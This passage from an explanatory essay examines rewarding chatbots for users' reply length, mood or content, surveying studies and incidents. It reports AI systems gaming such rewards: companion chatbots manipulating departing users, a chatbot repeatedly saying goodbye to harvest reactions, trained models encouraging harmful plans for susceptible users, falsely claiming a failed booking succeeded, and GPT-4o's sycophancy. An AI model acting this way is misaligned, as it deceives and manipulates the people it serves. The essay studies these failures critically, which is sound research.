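| 1 | Implicit, with an error | 7.12 |
| 2 | Explicit, with an error | 3.44 |
| 3 | Implicit, correct | 3.21 |
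| 4 | Explicit, correct | 1.68 |

Both kinds of erroneous question rank above both kinds of correct question. The middle two differ by only 0.23 words, with a standard error of about 0.37, so their order could be chance. But within each type, the gap between erroneous and correct questions is more than five times its standard error.

We can also calculate what would happen to the reward if an engineer improved the speech recognition. For implicit questions, the average reward is:

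average reward = 3.21 + 3.91 × share of questions containing an error

When the model makes errors in 25% of implicit questions, as in these calls, the average reward is 4.19. If an engineer cut the error rate to 5%, removing four-fifths of the errors, the average reward would fall by 19%, to 3.41. A developer who used the reward to choose between the two versions would keep the one with more errors.

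This is only a calculation, since nobody trained these systems on reply length. It assumes that callers would react the same way if errors became more or less common. Unlike these callers, satisfied users of an AI assistant may reply at length, in which case the same reward might favor good answers.

A direct test would be to reward an assistant for drawing longer replies from real users, then check whether it misunderstood or confused them more often. No published study appears to have done this. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*. They used the total length of users' replies over five turns as a reward and described it as a substitute for engagement. They also noted that longer replies could earn more for companies that charge by the amount of text.

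Their method, SCOPE, takes five candidate responses and estimates how the conversation might continue after each one. To do this quickly, it represents a conversation as a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change, so it doesn't have to write out imaginary conversations. It then picks the response with the best expected total, giving less weight to words that come later:

value = tokens in the next reply + 0.9 × value of the conversation after it

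Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. SCOPE's choices drew about 150 more tokens over five turns than random choices did, or about 30 more per reply. But in a set of everyday conversations, always choosing the longest candidate drew 72 fewer tokens than choosing at random.

In the example Chen and colleagues give, the user asks about favorite Hollywood actors, and SCOPE selects a response that begins "That's a tough one!" and praises two actors instead of a response that only names them. The selected response isn't confusing or provocative. But the "user" in these experiments was another language model, instructed to act like a person talking to a friend. It had no real task that a bad answer could spoil, and it couldn't leave out of frustration. Chen and colleagues also tested a reward for avoiding harmful content, but they didn't report whether rewarding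 length made the chosen responses more harmful or more confusing.

### Provoking users who say goodbye

Better evidence about provocation comes from research on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what happens when a companion tries to stop someone from leaving. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or continue for up to 10 more minutes.

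In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a goodbye and one of these responses, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines results from both experiments. Words per message is the average number of words divided by the average number of messages.

| Chatbot's response to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Words written afterwards | Words per message | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
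|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.23 | 2.48 | 11 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 10.52 | 11 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 9.89 | 11 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 13.83 | 9 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 16.06 | 10 | 74 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 17.39 | 5 | 43 |

All five manipulative responses made people write significantly more in total, from four to seven times as many words as after a plain farewell. People sent more messages, but the individual messages didn't get longer. After the "one more thing" response, they were less than half as long as after a plain farewell.

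Whether a reward would encourage these tactics therefore depends on how the developer counts people who leave. Keeping someone from leaving raises the average if a missing reply counts as zero words, but does little or nothing if the developer averages only the replies that exist. A reward for replies of at least 20 words would give little credit for "one more thing", while a reward for any reply would favor it strongly. This difference may help explain why BlenderBot's responses were most controversial under the any-reply reward.

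De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they had felt right after the chatbot's response. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect could have come about through a particular feeling. Anger accounted for some of the increase in words and messages after all five manipulative responses, but not for the extra time people spent. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain any of the increases.

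The result for anger is less certain because participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended. Some may have become angry while arguing, rather than argued because they were angry. The evidence about enjoyment is stronger. In a repeat of the "one more thing" test with 1,160 people, the tactic raised curiosity and the number of words without changing how much people expected to enjoy continuing.

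The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative response. In about three-quarters, the person said again that they were leaving. Replies were polite in about 43% of the conversations and negative in 15%, with comments such as "Sorry that's a little creepy". People were clearly curious in all of the "one more thing" conversations. The polite replies show that some people will write more out of politeness to a machine, even when it has just tried to manipulate them.

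These experiments show that provocation can work, but not that rewarding longer replies would teach a model to provoke users. The researchers wrote the instructions for the test and took the manipulative messages from existing apps. They had collected those messages by saying goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. Five of the apps responded manipulatively, at rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, while the wellness app Flourish never did. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though the company had published its work on selecting responses for engagement. The messages could have come from training, the characters' scripts or the companies' instructions.

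Provocation can also be affectionate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who sometimes exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation had, on average, more than twice as many messages. Affection might keep people talking, but people who were going to talk for hours might also be more likely to express it. The study did not measure the length of individual messages.

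### When Facebook gave points for long comments

In 2018, Facebook began rewarding long written responses on a much larger scale when it changed its News Feed to favor posts that sparked what it called meaningful social interactions. According to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), the company's internal points system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that comments earned 15 to 30 points depending on their length, and that single-character comments didn't count.

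A comment earned the same points whether or not the commenter liked the post. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 16,000 comments. Many came from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 to 30 points each, all 16,000 comments would count the same as 240,000 to 480,000 likes, before any adjustment for who wrote them.

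Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new system. Many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had become worse. Nieman Lab (2021) describes an outside report from 2019, which found that divisive subjects such as abortion and guns had become more prominent and that "angry" was the main reaction on many pages.

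This supports the concern about provocation, because people who wanted a high score learned to start arguments. But Facebook changed the value of several kinds of response at once, so we can't tell how much the points for long comments contributed. Its researchers put much of the blame on reshares, which spread posts to people who didn't know the author. A Facebook spokesperson told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change hadn't caused the world's divisions and that some had been growing for decades.

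A comment thread also gives people an audience and opponents. Someone may write 200 words under a post to win an argument in front of strangers, a motive they wouldn't have in a private chat with an assistant. Facebook's experience is better evidence that people will exploit a reward for comments than that the same methods would work for an assistant.

### How stronger optimization could change the result

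Pang and colleagues optimized for reply length only mildly. They chose from responses that BlenderBot could already write, so the classifier could select a tactic only if it appeared among the 20 candidates. If BlenderBot used a particular provocation in one response out of 1,000, and the classifier always ranked it first, choosing the best of 20 would raise its share to about 2%. That would be four of the 200 responses in the researchers' sample, probably too few for them to notice.

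Repeated training could make a rare tactic common. Suppose a provocation starts at 1% and always gets the top score. The developer has the model write four responses, trains it to write more like the winner, and repeats the process. If the model learned perfectly from each round, the share would be:

new share = 1 − (1 − old share)⁴

The share would be about 4% after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. Choosing once from 20 responses would raise it only to 18%. Developers usually slow this process with a penalty like the one that kept the MIT chatbot from asking a question in every message.

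An experiment at Meta shows how side effects can grow with the strength of a different reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, the heart emojis users can add to a response. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, then tested the versions on real users.

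| | No weight on love reactions | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Obvious gaming of the reward | No | No | Yes |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye over and over, even to users who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding longer replies seems to make a chatbot ask more questions, so stronger training on length might produce one that asks them constantly.

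Tripling the weight nearly tripled the gain in love reactions but quadrupled the loss of helpfulness. Nobody has run the same comparison for reply length, where the side effects might grow more slowly. But Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming at the lower weight. That is a reason not to treat the mild BlenderBot experiment as evidence that stronger training would be safe.

Stronger optimization wouldn't necessarily lead to provocation. If BlenderBot's users wrote 20 words mostly when they were enjoying themselves, training might make its responses more enjoyable. The judges' preference for the 20-word version is consistent with that. Training could also exploit mistakes in the classifier by finding responses, perhaps odd or irrelevant ones, that score well but don't make users write more.

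Checking whether users keep returning would catch some harmful tactics, but perhaps not the most effective ones. In the companion experiments, people who read that the chatbot had grabbed the user's arm were much more likely to say they would quit the app than people who read a neutral response. Those who read that it had "one more thing" to say found it more manipulative than the neutral response, but were no more likely to say they would quit. A developer who rewarded total words and rejected anything that drove users away might therefore keep the tactic that produced the most words.

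Pang and colleagues suggest putting a new version online, collecting new replies and training again. This could correct a chatbot that had started asking too many questions, if users answered unwanted questions briefly or left. But if they patiently wrote 20 words each time, training on length would reward the questions again.

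## Rewarding what a reply says instead of its length

A program that reads replies could distinguish a patient answer to an unwanted question from praise of the same length. It could score the reply's mood, and joyful replies were associated with less controversy in the BlenderBot experiment. But a mood score gives the whole answer one number, and a correction such as "I meant the lunch with the groom's parents" has hardly any mood to score. Newer methods try to use what the user wrote.

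### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

A language model can often fix its answer once the user has said what was wrong with it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* turns this ability into a learning signal. The researchers add the user's follow-up to the prompt and have the model recompute the probability of every token in its original answer, without writing a new one. The signal for each token is the change in its log-probability:

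A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) ÷ π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the answer before that token, x is the conversation up to the answer, and o is the user's follow-up. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model, when given the follow-up, provides the training signal for the same model without it.

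In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| The comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
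| "water" | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.22 |

The comma gets most of the blame because the answer should have ended after "YES". "Water" gets less because something had to follow "YES,". A reward for reply length would instead give the whole answer six points, one for each word of the user's complaint.

The researchers tell the model to use the follow-up as a guide for its answer. If they instead asked which answer had probably come before this complaint, the model would likely choose a wordy one, because wordy answers provoke such complaints.

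This method should also separate the two 24-word replies to the wedding toast. The delighted user praises the line about the canoe trip, so a model given that reply should assign the line a higher probability. The other user says to cut the canoe story, which should lower the probability. Nobody has run this test on the toast, but the researchers found strong signals after corrections, requests for revision and positive reactions. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero.

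### What the model learned from real conversations

The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favors conversations containing feedback. They then repeated the training with a random selection of the same size. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where higher scores are better:

| Test | What it measures | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
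|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often an AI judge prefers the answers, adjusted for their length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Mainly mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

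The gains are modest, and they shrink or disappear with random conversations. Still, the model improved without anyone labeling the replies as good or bad. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to copy the assistants' answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas learning from the follow-ups raised it to 46.1.

They also tested whether a model could adapt to one person's taste. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste, the model adapted again. This was an easier test than real conversation, because the researchers had told the simulated user to reply very briefly and to comment only on the preference being tested. Still, it shows that a model can learn a lot from a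 very short reply.

### When a complaint contains a new wish

Users can follow up to change their request as well as to judge the answer. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the method penalizes informal words such as "Hey". The researchers expect the model to write more formally the next time someone needs a work email, which is an improvement only if that person also wants a formal one.

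In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model judge whether complaints in real conversations should apply to everyone who makes the same request. The model judged that only 47.9% should. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is useful for that person but shouldn't apply to everyone who asks for one.

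They mainly argue that complaints are more useful for training than Liu and colleagues' mixed results suggest. They planted four kinds of error, one at a time, in 500 good answers. They asked two models to improve the 2,000 faulty versions, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. With real complaints, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%.

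The planted errors are better evidence than the real conversations, because the researchers knew what was wrong. For the real conversations, they had a model check whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favors answers written with access to the complaint. That check also agreed poorly with human labels, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a flaw in the AI judges often used to test such training. In the real cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who relied on the judge could wrongly conclude that the complaints hadn't helped.

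### Learning from answers that users disliked

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used complaints to choose which answers a model should avoid. As in other chat logs, complaints are easier to find than praise in WildFeedback, where GPT-4 had labeled about 12% of conversations as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction.

For each disliked answer, the model being trained writes a new one, usually after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training then teaches it to prefer the new answer to the disliked one by lowering this loss:

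loss = −log σ(β × (change for the new answer − change for the disliked answer))

Each change is the difference between an answer's log-probability now and in a frozen copy of the model. The function σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the changes count. Before any change, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and the model becomes twice as likely to write the new answer and half as likely to write the old one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The calculation doesn't use the complaint's length, so "SHORTER" counts as much as a complaint that runs to a paragraph.

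After two rounds of training with all the disliked answers, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, the set of hard questions that Liu and colleagues used. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after adjusting for answer length. Most of that adjusted gain came from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which users went from dissatisfied to satisfied.

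A rival method, SPIN, treated the answers that had satisfied users as the ones to prefer. When both methods used about 4,000 examples, SPIN lowered the WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds, while DRIFT raised it to 51.1. The satisfying answers came from older OpenAI models, and imitating old answers can make a newer model worse. DRIFT may have benefited from pushing the model away from old answers, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that models learn more from dissatisfaction than from satisfaction.

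DRIFT also worked about as well when GPT-4's ratings, instead of users' complaints, determined which answers to reject. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.9 on WildBench this way, and a larger one improved from 55.1 to 59.3. Researchers could test how much the complaints themselves contribute by rejecting randomly chosen answers from the same logs and comparing the results.

### Thanks for trying

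A program that reads replies can still misinterpret them. Ann, for example, said Bella's offer of coffee was sweet before turning it down. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) found that the same kind of politeness can ruin a model that learns from its users.

Kongsilp had a very small model work as the assistant in a simulated online shop by day and train each night on the purchases that a judge had accepted. The judge was a separate model that saw the shopper's request and reaction but not what the assistant had bought. An early version of the judge scored only how satisfied the reaction sounded. When the assistant bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, the shopper warmly thanked it for trying, in 23 words. The judge gave this the top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. Rewarding long or cheerful replies would probably have led to the same mistake.

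Of five runs with this judge, three collapsed after the first night, and the assistant almost stopped buying anything. Kongsilp then built a version that asks two questions:

1. Is the reaction a clear verdict on the result? Thanks for effort, sarcasm, hedging, silence and moving on without comment don't count, and the assistant learns nothing from them.
2. If it is clear, how good was the result?

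On 2,622 recorded reactions, the new judge mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Using a larger model might not solve the problem, since the much bigger model that labeled the training examples mistook about half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

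After two weeks, four of five runs with the new judge scored between 53 and 60 on a test of new purchases, close to the 63 of runs trained on the true outcome. The fifth had fallen to zero after learning from a single exchange in which the user politely gave up. By day 60, the other four had dropped to between 9 and 22. The judge let through only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcome, but Kongsilp couldn't establish whether this shortage caused the decline.

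The 1.0% figure may be optimistic because Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers and built the new judge after seeing the old one fail. The new judge's labeling guide included an example almost identical to a give-up from the earlier runs.

### When the user doesn't react

All these methods need the user to reply. The follow-up method couldn't use about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations because the user never wrote back after the first answer. Treating those answers as bad would be a mistake, since some users leave because they have what they need. Ignoring those conversations means learning only from the kinds of people and tasks that produce replies.

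Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe this problem using the button that copies an answer. Their model is:

observed feedback = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 if not. Action is 1 if the user is inclined to give feedback in that situation and 0 if not. A copy appears in the log only when both are 1:

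| | Inclined to give feedback | Not inclined |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copy | No copy |
| Disliked the answer | No copy | No copy |

People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a chatbot's side of a friendly conversation. The same missing copy should therefore mean different things. If a share *p* of users like an answer and a share *a* are inclined to copy, and the two are unrelated for that answer, then:

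chance that a user who didn't copy liked the answer = p(1 − a) ÷ (1 − pa)

Suppose 70% of users like the answer they get, whether it's a factual answer or a reply in a friendly chat, and users copy only answers they like. If 90% of those who like a factual answer copy it, there is a 19% chance that a user who didn't copy it liked it. If only 10% of those who like a chat reply copy it, that chance is 68%.

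The researchers trained one model to estimate whether a user likes an answer and another to estimate whether the user will react to it. They tested the method on three sets of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating which users would react. Their method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a method that treats every missing reaction as dislike.

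The two causes are hard to separate using logs alone, however. A copy rate of 7% could mean that 70% of users liked the answer and 10% of them copied it, or that 10% liked it and 70% of them copied it. The researchers' proof that their method is unbiased assumes that it correctly estimates how likely each user is to belong to each group.

This model would need to be adapted for written replies, because it is built so that any visible reaction counts as positive, and people also write to complain. A developer would need to estimate the chance of a reply separately for satisfied and dissatisfied users, and for different kinds of people, since users who know more about language models tend to correct them more often.

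### Approval can reward flattery

Even a perfect reader of replies would only discover what users approve of. They may approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for those plans. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with almost everyone else.

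The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped, but not always. In one task, the assistant had to book a trip with a tool that failed. It learned to claim that the booking had worked when trained without the filter. Filtering the data stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of harmful behavior, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such approval, but not how often real users would give it.

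In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before release, a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

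More recent evidence suggests that users can rate an assistant lower for being hard to sway. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a simulated user pushed for wrong answers. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree strongly. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other participants found theirs.

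But participants didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Rewarding approval might therefore make an assistant less willing to disagree, but no more flattering than it already is. Participants gave their ratings in a survey, so the study doesn't show what they would have written in their next message.

Complaints can also mislead training. Suppose an assistant correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." A model told to use that message as a guide may assign "Canberra" a lower probability, and training would then make the correct answer less likely. DRIFT could likewise treat the correct answer as one to avoid. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* warns that its method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model toward bad behavior.

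The same method can also reduce flattery if users object to it, because its effect depends on which behavior users reward or complain about. In one test, the model learned to suit a simulated user who disliked openings such as "Good question."

Standard safety tests may not catch the damage. Wang and colleagues found that DRIFT didn't make models more toxic or easier to trick into harmful answers, but neither test measures flattery. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on tests of toxicity or even flattery.

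### Users can't react to errors they don't notice

A user may also be pleased with a reply because they don't notice an error in it. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a small study of people's conversations with language models, the seven conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57. The ten in which users kept asking without getting a usable answer averaged 2.60. The researchers suggest that some users only partly noticed the errors. The groups are tiny, but the lower average for the second group is plausible because users can tell when they still don't have what they asked for.

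Kongsilp tested this more directly with simulated customer service. Customers could read what the assistant told them but couldn't see the database where it made bookings and changes. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. It didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and called the result perfect. The improved judge correctly classified this as clear approval, so the assistant learned from the failure as if it were a success.

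About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures of this kind. Reading the replies better couldn't have removed them, because the customers didn't know the assistant had failed. Over 30 days, the larger of the two assistants went from completing 23% of its test tasks to completing 4%. Assistants trained only on real successes also declined, from 23% to 13%, so false approval may not explain the whole drop. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

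### Length, sentiment and content compared

The table assumes that a developer rewards long replies, cheerful replies, or replies whose content indicates a good answer.

| Situation | Length | Sentiment | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delight and a correction have the same number of words | Gives both the same reward | Usually favors delight | Can reinforce the praised words and penalize the corrected ones |
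| A satisfied user writes only "thanks" | Gives almost no reward | Gives a high reward | Gives a reward if the thanks are for the result |
| A user warmly thanks the assistant for a failed attempt | Gives a high reward if the thanks are long | Gives a high reward | Gives a reward if the program mistakes courtesy for approval |
| A satisfied user asks for something new | Depends on how much there is to explain | Gives little information | May mistake the new wish for a complaint |
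| The user leaves without replying | Gives zero or has no data | Has no data | Has no data, unless the developer estimates why people don't reply |
| The user is pleased because they missed an error | May reward the error | Rewards the error | Rewards the error |
| Training finds an easy way to raise the reward | Needless questions or keeping people from leaving | Cheerful flattery | Flattery, false claims of success or giving in to a mistaken user |
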